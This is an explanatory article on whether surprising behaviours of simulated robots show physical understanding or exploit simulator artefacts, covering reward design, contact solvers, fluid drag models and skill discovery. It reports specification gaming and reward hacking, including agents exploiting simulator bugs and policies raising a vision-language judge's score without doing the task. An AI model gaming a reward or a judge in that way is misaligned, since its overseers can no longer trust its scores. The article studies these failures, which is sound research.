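# Do unexpected strategies in simulated robots show an understanding of physics or exploit simulator quirks?

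## What has to be judged when a simulated robot does something unexpected?

Engineers usually train a walking robot's controller in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, and then transfer it to the real machine. They define a score rather than the movements themselves, and a learning algorithm tries millions of movements, adjusting the controller to raise the score. This often produces a movement that nobody planned, such as a simulated humanoid crossing the floor on its hips. Researchers call a behaviour *emergent* when nobody programmed it and nothing in the score directly rewarded it. Some of these behaviours would work on a real robot, and others work only because of errors in the simulator's physics. A separate question is whether the controller has learned anything about physics or has only found a routine that scores well.

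### How a policy learns from reward

The usual name for the learned controller is a *policy*: a rule, nearly always a neural network, that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The score is the *reward*. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page documents a standard practice task of this kind. A human-shaped figure with 17 motorised joints has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. The policy receives 376 numbers describing the body's position, speed and forces, and sends out 17 torques. After each command the program computes

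reward = bonus for staying upright + forward speed − cost of motor effort − cost of hard impacts

with a weight on each term. Commands follow one another every 0.015 seconds, and an attempt (an *episode*) lasts at most 1,000 of them, or 15 seconds of simulated time. It ends early if the torso leaves a permitted range of heights, which in practice means that the figure has fallen. A single switch turns this fall rule off.

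At the start of training the commands are close to random and the figure collapses. The algorithm runs many episodes and shifts the network's weights so that commands followed by more reward become more likely. Formally, it searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵏ R(sₖ, aₖ)

where sₖ is the simulated state at step k, aₖ the command, R the reward, and γ a number just below 1 that makes later reward count slightly less. Nothing in this sum refers to whether a real body could move that way, or to what the designer had in mind. Either consideration affects the result only so far as somebody has built it into the simulator or the reward.

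Freeman, Frey and colleagues (2021) write in *Brax* that the search takes millions to billions of simulated steps, even for tasks whose state takes only hundreds of numbers to describe. At 0.015 seconds a step, a billion steps come to about 174 days of continuous movement. Brax, the simulator they built at Google, runs millions of steps a second for a simple four-legged figure on one specialised chip.

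### What happens in one time step

The *physics engine* is the part of the simulator that computes motion. Brax, one such engine, stores a position, an orientation, a velocity and a rate of rotation for every body part, and advances the scene in short *time steps*. In each step, it first moves the parts at their current speeds. It then computes the forces that hold the joints together and those from motors and collisions, and uses them to update the speeds.

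Collisions are hard to simulate because real feet and floors press on each other continuously, while an engine computes only separate instants. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), a study of simulated humanoids that walk and handle objects, uses engine steps of 1/120 of a second. A foot coming down at 3 metres a second travels 2.5 centimetres in that time, so it can be above the floor at one instant and inside it at the next. The *contact solver*, the routine that computes forces between touching bodies, then has to push the two apart. In this study it makes only four passes over the contacts and can separate overlapping bodies at no more than 10 metres a second.

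These approximations are reasonable compromises between accuracy and speed. A *simulator artefact* is an effect that arises from them, or from a bug, and that the real system would not show. Some engineers replace the hand-written engine with a *learned simulator*, a neural network trained to predict the next state. Its errors can't be traced to a similar list of settings.

An algorithm that tries millions of movements and keeps those that score well will eventually try one that triggers a simulator artefact, and it will keep that movement if the artefact raises the score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this as inevitable and describes policies that excel in simulation but fail badly once deployed. That is too strong as a general rule, because engineers commonly move walking policies from simulators to hardware, as Singh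 (2026) notes in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*.

Singh's results show that average accuracy in a learned simulator does little to prevent policies from failing outside it. He adjusted 18 copies of a published learned simulator for a four-legged robot, using new data. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed when Singh ran them in a separate physics model. One weak spot is that a small predictor network determines what counts as a fall in the learned simulator. Singh tested only one robot and one gait, built the separate physics model himself, and used no hardware, so the exact failure rate means little for other cases.

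### Three questions that people run together

When a simulated robot moves oddly, people tend to ask whether it has understood physics or cheated. This combines separate questions about the world, the network and the designer.

One must judge whether the effect that a strategy relies on exists outside the simulator. Anyone who wants to deploy the policy needs to know this, because a strategy built on an artefact will fail on a real robot. The answer depends on whether the simulator is accurate in the places that the strategy relies on, rather than on its overall quality. The lecture notes *Reticulating Splines* mention a study of autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one, but add that two systems with nearly identical behaviour can behave completely differently once a controller is acting on them. Usually nobody knows beforehand which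 places a strategy will rely on, so each effect has to be judged separately.

One thing to judge is whether the policy tracks the cause of the effect. A *causal factor* is a property of the environment, such as mass, friction or wind, that changes what an action brings about. A policy tracks a causal factor if its commands change suitably when the factor changes. "Physical understanding" can have a modest, testable meaning here, namely competence that follows the physical variables that matter and carries over when they change. Claims about what a network has learned depend on whether it tracks such factors, and the evidence for them comes from varying the conditions or looking inside the network. Success on the training task is weak evidence, because a policy that has only walked on one floor, where friction never varied, gains nothing by responding to friction.

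One question is whether the designer wanted the strategy. That depends on the designer's intentions, so measuring the robot can't answer it. The question matters for fixing the task, because an unwanted strategy calls for a change to the reward or the rules even when its physics is correct.

The effect and the tracking are independent, which is easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose a simulated arm has to get a box across a table, and the contact solver throws overlapping bodies apart too violently.

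| | The policy tracks the cause | The policy repeats a routine |
|---|---|---|
| **The effect exists in the real world** | The arm pushes harder when the box is heavier. | The arm gives every box the same push, which suits the one weight used in training. |
| **The effect exists only in the simulator** | The arm forces its hand into the box so that the solver throws the box forward, and presses in deeper when the box is heavier. | The arm makes the same jab every time, and at the training weight the jab happens to set off the throw. |

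The usual opposition between understanding and cheating covers only the upper left and lower right cells. The other two cause the mistakes. An arm with one fixed push may perform perfectly on a real table as long as the boxes weigh the same, and an onlooker will credit it with more understanding than it has. An arm that adjusts its hand to the solver's error would pass a test of sensitivity to mass but still be useless on hardware, because it has accurately learned a law that holds only in the simulator.

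*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes a possible real case of an agent tracking a false law. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. In some runs the agent moved so that the monsters never fired, and when a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that put it out. This does not work in the real game. Because the agent also received the simulator's internal state as input, it may well have been reacting to the quantities that governed the fireballs. The story includes no test that would distinguish this from a lucky habit.

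### Exploits and specification gaming

The standard term for strategies that score well in an unwanted way is *specification gaming*. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their Lego example, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. This did not depend on a simulator bug, because flipping a real block would also raise its bottom face.

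Krakovna and colleagues also count strategies that use simulator bugs as specification gaming, and give the example of a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* likewise includes robots that move in physically impossible ways. This broad usage makes sense for designing rewards, since the score has gone up and the task remains undone whether or not a bug is involved. But it hides the main point for judging what a strategy shows about physics, which is whether the strategy's success depends on a simulator artefact. Here, *exploit* refers only to strategies that do depend on one.

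A strategy can therefore be gaming, an exploit, or both. Flipping the block is gaming but not an exploit. The walker with hooked legs is both, if Krakovna and colleagues are right that a bug made its movement possible. The arm that uses the solver to throw the box is an exploit, but it isn't gaming if the designer wanted only to see the box on the far side.

*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), which compares ways of preparing simulated furniture for robot training, reports a borderline case. Policies closed the cabinets in 100% of trials under every method, although some cabinets behaved implausibly and the policies had to keep pushing to compensate. The paper describes this as exploiting simulator artefacts. One could equally say the policies succeeded despite the artefacts, since persistent pushing shuts real doors too. Either way, the perfect score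 is not evidence that the cabinets' physics was right.

### The humanoid that moved without its feet

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, looked for many different gaits for walkers simulated in Brax, rather than the one that ordinary training finds. For the humanoid, they used a grid whose axes are the shares of time that the left and right feet spend on the ground. For each cell, their algorithm looks for a policy that is fast and stable and uses little energy. In one jumping gait, for example, the left foot was on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

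The team later told Dharna and colleagues that when they removed the fall rule, the humanoid dropped to the ground at once and propelled itself forward with its hips, torso and hands in the air, almost as if gliding. Each foot touched the ground close to 0% of the time, a value that the team had assumed no gait could reach. The rule ends an episode when the figure falls, so that its thrashing on the ground doesn't lower the score of the good steps that came before. It also prevents the figure from learning any way of moving that keeps the torso low. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) rates the rules for starting and ending an episode, alongside the reward, as a strong influence on what a walking robot learns.

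Nobody has shown whether the humanoid's strategy would work outside the simulator. Dharna and colleagues group it with the box-surfing agents of a hide-and-seek experiment and write that both exploited bugs in a hand-written engine, but they do not identify the bug in the humanoid's case. They also compare the humanoid with a six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved without using its feet. Both had a foot-contact score near zero, but that does not show whether either relied on a simulator artefact.

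Pushing oneself along the floor on one's hips is mechanically ordinary, and small children do it. The gliding is more suspicious, because how far a body slides depends on friction, which the contact solver has to approximate. Freeman and colleagues also report that Brax, like other engines, does not conserve momentum and energy exactly, and that its humanoid is not identical to the one in MuJoCo, the engine it was modelled on. Running the same policy in a second engine, or with a shorter time step, would have helped show whether the gliding was a simulator quirk. The account does not mention either test or any trial on hardware, and Batra and colleagues had left real robots to future work in the 2023 paper.

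There is even less evidence about tracking. The account describes no run with a rougher floor, a slope or a heavier torso, so it does not show whether the policy adjusts its push to the friction under it or cycles through one fixed motion. For the gaits in the 2023 paper, the team re-ran every policy 50 times and averaged the results. Such a check shows that a gait repeats under small random variations, but not whether the policy responds to friction, because the re-runs do not change the floor.

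Whether the designers wanted this behaviour depends on which of their aims is considered. The benchmark task is walking, which the figure did not do, but the reward was for forward movement, which it achieved. Batra's team had also deliberately switched off the fall rule to see what would happen, and they were using an algorithm that steers towards foot-contact values it has not yet covered. Near-zero contact was one corner of their grid, so the search was already pushing towards it, and without the fall rule, lying down was an obvious way to get there. Krakovna and colleagues concede that wanted and unwanted solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. The hip slide is specification gaming if judged by the walking task, but it is close to what the team asked for in their experiment.

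## When do researchers call a learned behaviour "semantically meaningful"?

Researchers call a learned behaviour *semantically meaningful* when people can describe it by its function, as in "lifting the block to weigh it", "catching the wind" or "passing the object on in relay". Such a description goes beyond the recorded motion. The physics engine behind the hip-sliding humanoid, for example, computed only positions, speeds and forces, and people added the description "sliding on its hips" afterwards. Papers differ widely in the evidence they offer for these descriptions.

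In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to find out how objects differ. They then asked whether the resulting movements were semantically meaningful, by which they meant that a human could interpret them.

### How Causal Curiosity rewards an experiment

A person who wants to know which of two closed boxes is full will probably lift them. Pushing them is a worse test, because how far a box slides depends on its size and the friction under it as well as its mass. Sontakke and colleagues wanted an algorithm to find tests like lifting without being rewarded for lifting.

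They state formally what makes a property h a causal factor:

p(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ p(o | do(h = v′), a)

Here p is probability, a is a fixed sequence of motor commands, o is the resulting record of observations, and do(h = v) means setting h to the value v. The definition also requires that at least one sequence of commands divide the records into clearly separate groups. For mass, the groups might be "the block rises" and "the block stays put".

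Most of the experiments use a simulated robot with three fingers and a single block, in an engine called PyBullet. The simplest set-up has five copies of the scene, identical except that the block weighs between 0.1 and 0.5 kg. The search for a good test then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm draws 30 random plans, each a sequence of six motor commands.
2. It runs every plan in all five scenes and records the block's position and orientation over time. This record is the *trajectory*.
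3. For each plan, it sorts the five trajectories into two groups.
4. It scores the plan by how cleanly the two groups separate.
5. It keeps the best tenth of the plans, uses them to adjust the distribution from which it draws the next 30, and repeats this for ten rounds.

With C₁ and C₂ for the two groups, the score is

min d(x, y) − max d(x, x′) − max d(y, y′)

where x and x′ are trajectories in C₁, and y and y′ are trajectories in C₂. The first term is the smallest distance between the groups, and the other two are the largest distances inside each group. The distance d comes from a method that stretches or squeezes time to line up two recordings, so that two similar lifts count as similar even if one starts slightly later.

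A simplified, invented example shows which plans this favours. It represents each trajectory by one number, which is the block's greatest height for a lifting plan and the distance the block slides for a pushing plan.

| Mass of block | Lifting plan: height | Pushing plan: distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.2 kg | 19 cm | 24 cm |
| 0.3 kg | 18 cm | 18 cm |
| 0.4 kg | 1 cm | 12 cm |
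| 0.5 kg | 0 cm | 6 cm |

The lifting plan divides the blocks into the three lightest and the two heaviest. The gap between the groups is 18 − 1 = 17, the spreads inside them are 2 and 1, and the score is 17 − 2 − 1 = 14. The pushing plan's best score is −12, which any division into lighter and heavier blocks gives. A plan that never touches the block scores higher, at 0, because all five trajectories are the same. But pushing separates every pair of neighbouring masses by 6 cm, and lifting separates all but one of those pairs by only 1 cm.

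The score therefore favours tests with an all-or-nothing result. Sontakke and colleagues justify the score by simplicity, arguing that two groups are nearly enough to describe the trajectories if only one cause shapes them, but leave a lot unexplained if several independent causes do. The example shows that the single cause must also have an effect with a threshold. Lifting has one, since a given effort either gets a block off the ground or doesn't.

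Once a plan has split the scenes into groups, the algorithm looks for a new plan to split each group again, working on one group at a time. In the largest set-up, with 60 scenes that vary in mass, size and shape, this produces a tree in which each level corresponds to one causal factor. Every block ends up with labels such as heavy, small and round. The number of plans doubles with each level, and Sontakke and colleagues accept that the method would require a great deal of computation with hundreds of factors.

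The robot uses the same six commands for every block. It does not lift harder when the block is heavy, so the movement doesn't track mass in the sense used for the arm and the box. Only the sorting afterwards distinguishes the blocks by mass. A different policy that later receives the label "heavy" as an input could track mass.

### What the robots did, and how anyone knows

The robot learned what Sontakke and colleagues call a "perfect grasp-and-lift behavior" to tell apart blocks of different mass. With other *random seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, it lifted the blocks by using the wall for support. It told cubes from spheres by pushing them gently, which made the spheres roll. The team also trained several jointed figures in the MuJoCo engine, with body masses from half to one and a half times the default. The Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned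 a front flip. The one-legged Hopper learned to hop and, according to the paper, did so "to gauge its own mass".

All of these names come from people watching videos. There is little other evidence for the flip and the hop, since the paper illustrates them with still images. The training score rewards separation by mass, so a flip that scored well presumably differed between heavy and light bodies. But hopping is almost the only thing a one-legged robot can do, and calling it a way of gauging mass adds a purpose that the images don't show.

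The case for lifting is better. In one run, Sontakke and colleagues gave the scoring step only the height of the block, and plotted that height over time for each scene. The lines fell into two groups. The heavy blocks hardly left the ground, while the light ones rose, dropped and bounced. The plot shows that the movement sorts blocks by mass, whatever one calls it. But the lifting is less surprising given that a plan could only score by changing the block's height. When the team supplied only a horizontal coordinate, the robot learned to push in that direction instead.

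The team also claims that only mass affects the result of a perfect lift. Their set-ups can't fully support this, because they varied mass, size and shape but not friction. Fingers hold a block by friction, so a slippery block might stay on the table like a heavy one, and the algorithm would give both the same label.

In one experiment, the team took behaviours learned for telling blocks apart and trained them further to lift a block to a set height or send it off at a set speed. The retrained behaviours performed as well as a planner trained from scratch, and learning the original behaviours through the separation score took about 2.5 times less data than learning similar ones through a task reward. This is useful evidence that the robot had learned to lift, but it doesn't show whether the robot lifted blocks to weigh them. In another experiment, the team rewarded clean separation and task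 success together, and performance suffered because the two aims conflict. The best weighing plan lifts half the blocks and fails on the rest.

The other experiment tests the labels. A policy that received them learned to place and orient blocks weighing 0.1 to 0.5 kg, and was then tested on blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg. Over ten seeds it clearly outperformed a policy trained on the same scenes without labels, so the labels carried something useful about mass. But neither this comparison policy nor a second one, trained only on the test scenes, got information about mass from any other source. The result therefore suggests that knowing the mass helps, but it doesn't show that lifting is the way to find it out.

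### The arm that threw its tool

Most reports of unexpected behaviour lack a built-in measure of this kind. In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use*, Nguyen and Choe (2020) trained a simulated arm with three joints and a gripper to pick up a tool and drag a small object to the bottom edge of a rectangular arena. The object started out of the gripper's reach, and the tool was shaped like a T, an L or an I. The policy received camera images and joint readings, and had 500 steps of 10 milliseconds each to finish.

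The reward rose in stages as the gripper reached the tool, held it and brought its tip to the object. When the object reached the bottom edge, the policy received 300 points plus 3 for every remaining step. In 100 test episodes per tool, the policy succeeded 62% of the time with the T tool, 50% with the L and 45% with the I.

The I-shaped tool has no hook, so the object easily slips off it. The arm usually made up for this with a very wide sweep. Sometimes it swung the tool like a bat to hit the object towards the edge, and sometimes it let go of the tool, which flew into the object and knocked it there. The reward had no term for any of these movements.

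Nguyen and Choe classified the behaviours by looking at the episodes, which they describe as a "rough interpretation of the agent's strategy". They counted each kind by tool and by the object's starting position. With the I-shaped tool, hitting and throwing each made up 11.11% of the 45 successes, or five episodes each. The arm threw the L-shaped tool in one episode and the T-shaped tool in none. These counts are enough to show that the behaviours occur, but too small to show much about when.

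Sorting by eye can also lead to errors. When the tip of the L pointed away from the object, the arm either used the tool as a stick or moved it round to hook the object from the other side. The paper's text reports 60% for the stick and 40% for the hook, but the table beside it reports the reverse. The breakdown by position matches the table, so the text is probably wrong.

The throwing is harder to interpret. Nguyen and Choe offer two explanations. One is that the reward at the end depends only on where the object is, so the policy has no reason to keep hold of the tool. The other is that the grip was weak and the arm was about to lose the tool anyway, in which case "dropping" would be more accurate than "throwing". The recorded commands would help tell the two apart. The gripper closes when its command is above zero and opens otherwise, so a tool that leaves a closing gripper has slipped.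 An opening command would be weaker evidence of a throw, because this policy draws its commands partly at random.

Nguyen and Choe suggest that hitting might show an ability to exploit the physics of the environment. "Exploit" here means "make use of", since real arms can also hit and throw things and nothing in the paper points to a simulator artefact. Nguyen and Choe list the throw among the arm's "more ingenious strategies", though one could call it specification gaming because the task was to drag the object.

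### Four criteria and how the cases fare

Neither paper defines exactly when a behaviour is meaningful. Their arguments rely on two criteria, that a person can name the behaviour and that it distinguishes a physical property. Researchers could also check these claims by testing whether the behaviour recurs across seeds and whether removing it lowers performance.

| Criterion | Lifting blocks | Front flip and hop | Hitting and throwing |
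|---|---|---|---|
| A person can name it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a throw may be a slip |
| It distinguishes a physical property | Yes, measured for mass | Claimed, shown in images | Not tested |
| It recurs across seeds | Lifting does, grasping does not | Not reported | Not reported |
| Removing it lowers performance | Tested only for the labels | Not tested | Not tested |

Naming is the easiest criterion to satisfy. It depends on the observer's vocabulary as much as on the robot, and people readily see purposes in movement. It can also exclude good behaviour, since a robot might weigh a block by jiggling it in a way that no human would think of or have a word for.

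Distinguishing a physical property is a stronger criterion because researchers can measure it without naming the behaviour. But Causal Curiosity trains its algorithm to do this, so success shows mainly that the training worked. The criterion is harder to apply outside such experiments. The tool-using arm behaved differently with different tools, which is some evidence that its policy responds to shape, but it hit objects to move them, not to test their properties.

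Whether a behaviour recurs depends on how broadly researchers describe it. "Lifting" recurred across the seeds that Sontakke and colleagues mention, but "grasping and lifting" did not, because some runs used the wall. Nguyen and Choe ran five training sessions that all reached a similar reward, but they don't break down the behaviour counts by session. Even if a behaviour did recur across sessions, that would show only that the task and the simulator together favour the movement.

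Removing a behaviour comes closest to showing that it contributes to a policy's success. Sontakke and colleagues compared their policy with an unlabelled one, so they removed the labels rather than the lifting. For the arm, the result would depend on how the throwing was removed. Disallowing the five throws in the finished policy would cut its success with the I-shaped tool from 45% to 40%. A policy retrained with a rule against letting go might find another method and succeed just as often. That would show that throwing was replaceable, even though it had been useful to the original policy.

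### Passing every criterion with an artefact

A behaviour can satisfy all four criteria and still be an exploit. In the five-block example, a faulty contact solver might respond to a finger pressing into a block by pushing the two apart with the same impulse, whatever the block's mass. A block with twice the mass would then leave at half the speed and rise a quarter as high. If the lightest block rose 50 cm, the others would reach about 12.5, 5.6, 3.1 and 2 cm.

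The algorithm would put the lightest block in one group and the remaining four in another. The gap between the groups is 37.5 and their spreads are 0 and 10.5, which gives a score of 27. The search would therefore rank the faulty kick above the proper lift, which scored 14.

Observers might well say that the robot tosses blocks to find out how heavy they are. The toss does separate a light block from heavier ones. It would probably recur across seeds, since every run uses the same faulty solver, which kicks the block upward when the finger sinks into it, and the kick earns more reward than lifting. If a later policy used the resulting labels, removing the toss would lower its performance. On a real robot, this kick wouldn't occur because the finger can't sink into the block.

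All four checks miss the fault because they run inside the simulator that contains it. They can show that a behaviour is orderly and useful in that simulator. To find out whether its physics is real, researchers need to compare it with what happens elsewhere, such as in another physics engine or on a real robot.

There is no sign that the published lifting worked like this. Grasping and raising a block is ordinary mechanics, and pressing a block against a wall also works in reality if there is enough friction. But Sontakke and colleagues did all their experiments in simulation, and a lift against a wall depends on several simultaneous contacts that the solver has to compute correctly.

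### When a model does the naming

Researchers have since begun to build judgements of meaning into training. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person still makes the initial judgement, watching short segments of movement and labelling each one with a category, such as running, or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The policy is then assigned a category and earns more reward the more confidently the network predicts that category from its movement.

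Most of the labels in these experiments came from a program that imitates a human. In a small trial, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a point moving around a flat room. Their labels differed from the program's 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target area. Hussonnois and colleagues concede that their method learns only skills that are meaningful to humans, but they consider this desirable for their purpose.

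Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, leave out the human labeller. They use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. For each image of the robot, CLIP compares two descriptions, for example "stands normally" and "flips over". The reward is then

r = f(s′) × r_skill

where r_skill is a reward for moving in varied ways, s′ is the state the robot has just reached, and f(s′) is 1 if the image is closer to the wanted description and usually 0 if it is closer to the unwanted one. When the robot's state is available as numbers, a chatbot instead writes a short program for f, such as a check on whether the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees.

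Their main example is a simulated cheetah that they want to stop from flipping, because flips could damage a real robot. The cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes under the method without CLIP, but rarely under the method with it. Sontakke and colleagues had presented a front flip by a very similar figure as semantically meaningful. The two judgements are compatible, since a flip can separate heavy bodies from light ones and also be bad for the hardware. But the difference between them means that a score for meaningfulness depends on what somebody wrote in the description.

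Other projects bring in the human element differently. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 which of two images from a simulation was more interesting, and trained a reward on its answers. On a simulated desk, the resulting robot arm interacted with most objects more often than arms that simply sought novelty did. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) grounds meaning in reference motions such as walking and punching, so that a humanoid learns these and variations on them.

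These methods change how useful a behaviour's name is as evidence. If a robot trained only to separate blocks by mass lifts them, it is at least notable that people recognise the movement. But if the training rewards movements that look like lifting, the resemblance is expected and supports no conclusion about what else the policy has learned.

They also give the policy a judge to exploit as well as the simulator. *SOLE-R1* (2026) finds that when general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, provide the reward, robots mostly fail by learning behaviour that raises judged progress without solving the task. Sancaktar and colleagues saw a mild form of this specification gaming in a dungeon game. When they rewarded only what GPT-4 judged interesting, the agent carried a key to a chest and then hovered there, because opening the chest would have ended the episode.

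Some of the judges' mistakes are crude. In *RoboReward* (2026), a leading model gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding it in the air. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the judging model's scores were about one point above human scores across roughly 100 episodes, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing had moved. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a classifier that had learned to judge by the colour of the ground instead of the robot's posture.

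*PhySA* (2026) tries to catch such errors with a bait policy, which trains a simulated humanoid only to keep its torso upright and swing its arms evenly. The same judge then scores the bait and the full method. The bait's average scores at its three settings ranged from 4.81 to 5.02, compared with 4.92 for the full method. *PhySA* presents this as reassuring because the bait did not clearly win. But the full method didn't clearly win either, and scores from a judge that can't tell a cosmetic gait from the intended one are weak evidence that the intended one is good.

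Newer scoring instructions address physics more directly, at least for model-generated videos. *Dream.exe* (2026) has the judge look for bodies that pass into each other and for objects that follow a gripper without contact. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) requires the judge to state how the outcome came about, for instance whether the robot pushed the object or the object teleported, before declaring success. This improves on judging the final frame because the judge would mark down an object that jumps to its goal by itself.

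It would still be poor at catching exploits of the solver's kick. *Dream.exe* shows its judge six frames from each video, but a finger may sink a millimetre into a block for only a few hundredths of a second. The judge would see a hand touch a block and the block fly up, which looks like a toss. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) says its own scores assess "visible plausibility", not verified physics.

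## Do catching the wind and passing an object in relay use real physics?

*GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to Causal Curiosity, describes simulated robots that catch the wind and simulated fingers that pass a block along in relay. The researchers wanted a robot to notice a change in something that had stayed constant during training. Their motivating example is an autopilot trained in crosswinds that then loses an engine. If it mistakes the engine failure for a strong wind, it may increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead swing the aircraft from side to side to find out what is wrong.

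The GalilAI method searches for a test manoeuvre of this kind. Suppose a robot has trained with bodies of different mass, always in still air, and then encounters wind. The method selects the training scenes most similar to the new one and runs the Causal Curiosity search on them and the new scene together. If the new scene ends up in a group of its own, the method flags an unfamiliar factor.

### What the paper reports about wind

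Sontakke and colleagues ran their wind experiments with three simulated robots, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker, in the MuJoCo engine. They write that a robot "learnt to use its body as a sail" and let the wind carry it. It also did front flips and rolls in the direction of the wind. Their method detected wind fairly easily, most accurately with Half-Cheetah.

The description of the sail comes from watching the robots. The paper does not report how often they sailed or how much of the body faced the wind. But the behaviour is plausible because the score rewards plans that produce different results in windy and calm scenes, and letting the wind carry the body a long way makes that difference large.

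As in the lifting experiments, the robot follows a fixed plan and doesn't respond to what it is testing. Videos on the *GalilAI* project page show the same commands with and without wind, so the robot makes its sailing movement even in still air. According to the page, the robots did this "to see how far the wind carried them along". That explains why the search kept the plan, but it doesn't describe anything the robot does while following it.

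### How an engine computes the force of the wind

The usual formula for the force of moving air on an object is

F = ½ ρ C A v²

where ρ is the density of the air, A the area facing the flow, v the speed of the air relative to the object, and C a *drag coefficient* that depends on the object's shape. Doubling the area doubles the force, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

A full simulation of the air would be too slow for MuJoCo's purposes, so the engine uses shortcuts. The simpler of the two models in MuJoCo's *Fluid forces* documentation replaces every body part by a box. Its main term, for the force along one axis of the box, is

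F = 2 ρ r₁ r₂ v²

where r₁ and r₂ are half the width and half the height of the face that meets the air. The area of that face is 4r₁r₂, so this is the usual formula with a drag coefficient of 1. For a real square plate the coefficient is a little higher. A second term, for the air's viscosity, is negligible at the speeds and sizes used here.

Take a solid panel 0.4 metres square and 2 centimetres thick, in a wind of 5 metres a second, with air of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. The force is

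- face-on: 2 × 1.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 5² = 2.4 newtons
- edge-on: 2 × 1.2 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 5² = 0.12 newtons

Turning the broad side to the wind therefore makes the force 20 times larger. The engine also subtracts the wind from each part's velocity. If the panel is drifting downwind at 2 metres a second, its speed relative to the wind is 3 metres a second and the force drops to 0.86 newtons. The wind can't blow the panel faster than the wind itself is moving, which also matches real physics.

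So a robot that gains force by turning its broad side to the wind is using a real effect, though its size in simulation depends on the engine's settings. MuJoCo's second model, which users switch on for individual shapes, treats each of those shapes as an ellipsoid. With the panel's half-widths and the default coefficients, its drag formula gives 1.9 newtons face-on and 0.99 newtons edge-on, so turning to the wind less than doubles the force. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this model may overestimate how much energy the air takes out of a movement.

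The density matters even more. MuJoCo computes no force from the air until the user sets a density or a viscosity above zero, and the main text of the GalilAI paper gives neither. To slide a hypothetical 10-kilogram robot across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the wind has to push with about 49 newtons. If the robot has the panel's area, that takes a wind of about 23 metres a second, which is a strong gale. If the user enters the density of water instead of air, a "wind" of only 5 metres a second pushes with 2,000 newtons. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether the fluid that pushed the robots was closer to air or to water.

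### Sheltered panels and empty frames

If a second panel stands directly behind the first, both facing the wind, in reality the first panel slows the air that reaches the second. How much it slows depends on the distance between them. If the wind there drops to 2 metres a second, the force on the second panel is only 2.4 × (2/5)² = 0.38 newtons, and the total force on the pair is about 2.8 newtons.

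MuJoCo's models are *stateless*, meaning that the engine doesn't track the air's motion, so the first panel can't slow the air for the second. Each panel receives the full 2.4 newtons, and the pair receives 4.8. The error grows with every panel added. Ten panels, one behind another, would receive 24 newtons, although in reality most would be sheltered by the others.

A policy that turns its broad side to the wind doesn't need this error, but one that folds the body into a stack of plates and moves only because each plate receives the full force is exploiting it. The published sail is probably somewhere in between. Half-Cheetah moves in a flat plane with one leg behind the other, so a real wind along its path would have to pass the front leg before reaching the rear one. MuJoCo's formula applies the full wind to both legs. Some of the force on the sail was therefore probably an artefact, but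 the paper doesn't show whether the robot would have stayed put without it.

The box causes another error, because MuJoCo calculates its size from how the mass is distributed rather than from the object's outline. For a solid panel of even density, the box matches the outline. For a bare square frame of thin rods, also 0.4 metres across, the box comes out √2 times as wide and as high as the frame, with twice the area. MuJoCo therefore pushes the empty frame with 4.8 newtons, twice the force on the solid panel, although real wind would blow through the hole. A search that designs bodies as well as movements could exploit this error by replacing solid sails with empty frames.

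Other engines simplify drag differently. The drag formula in Vortex Studio's *Fluid Interaction Technical Notes* uses the cross-sectional area facing the flow and a drag coefficient that the user can set separately for each direction. Running the frame in both engines would probably expose the error with the box, but it might not expose the one with the sheltered panel, because the inputs to Vortex's formula (coefficient, density, relative speed and area) don't include shelter either.

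A simulator that leaves out some physics can also keep a robot from finding a strategy that works in reality. Albatrosses gain energy by passing back and forth between slow air near the water and faster air above it, a technique called *dynamic soaring*. MuJoCo's built-in wind has the same speed at every height, so a robot in it could not gain energy this way. *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow* (2026) describes a simulated glider that learned dynamic soaring in a wind field written to resemble the air behind ocean waves. The policy receives the local wind and the glider's state at every step. It kept the glider soaring at wind speeds from 6 to 20 metres a second, whether the target lay downwind, across the wind or upwind.

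### Gliders that learned to soar outdoors

Researchers have tested another kind of learned soaring in real air. Birds of prey and glider pilots climb by circling in *thermals*, columns of warm air that rise from heated ground. The air in and around a thermal is turbulent, so a short gust can feel like the start of a good climb.

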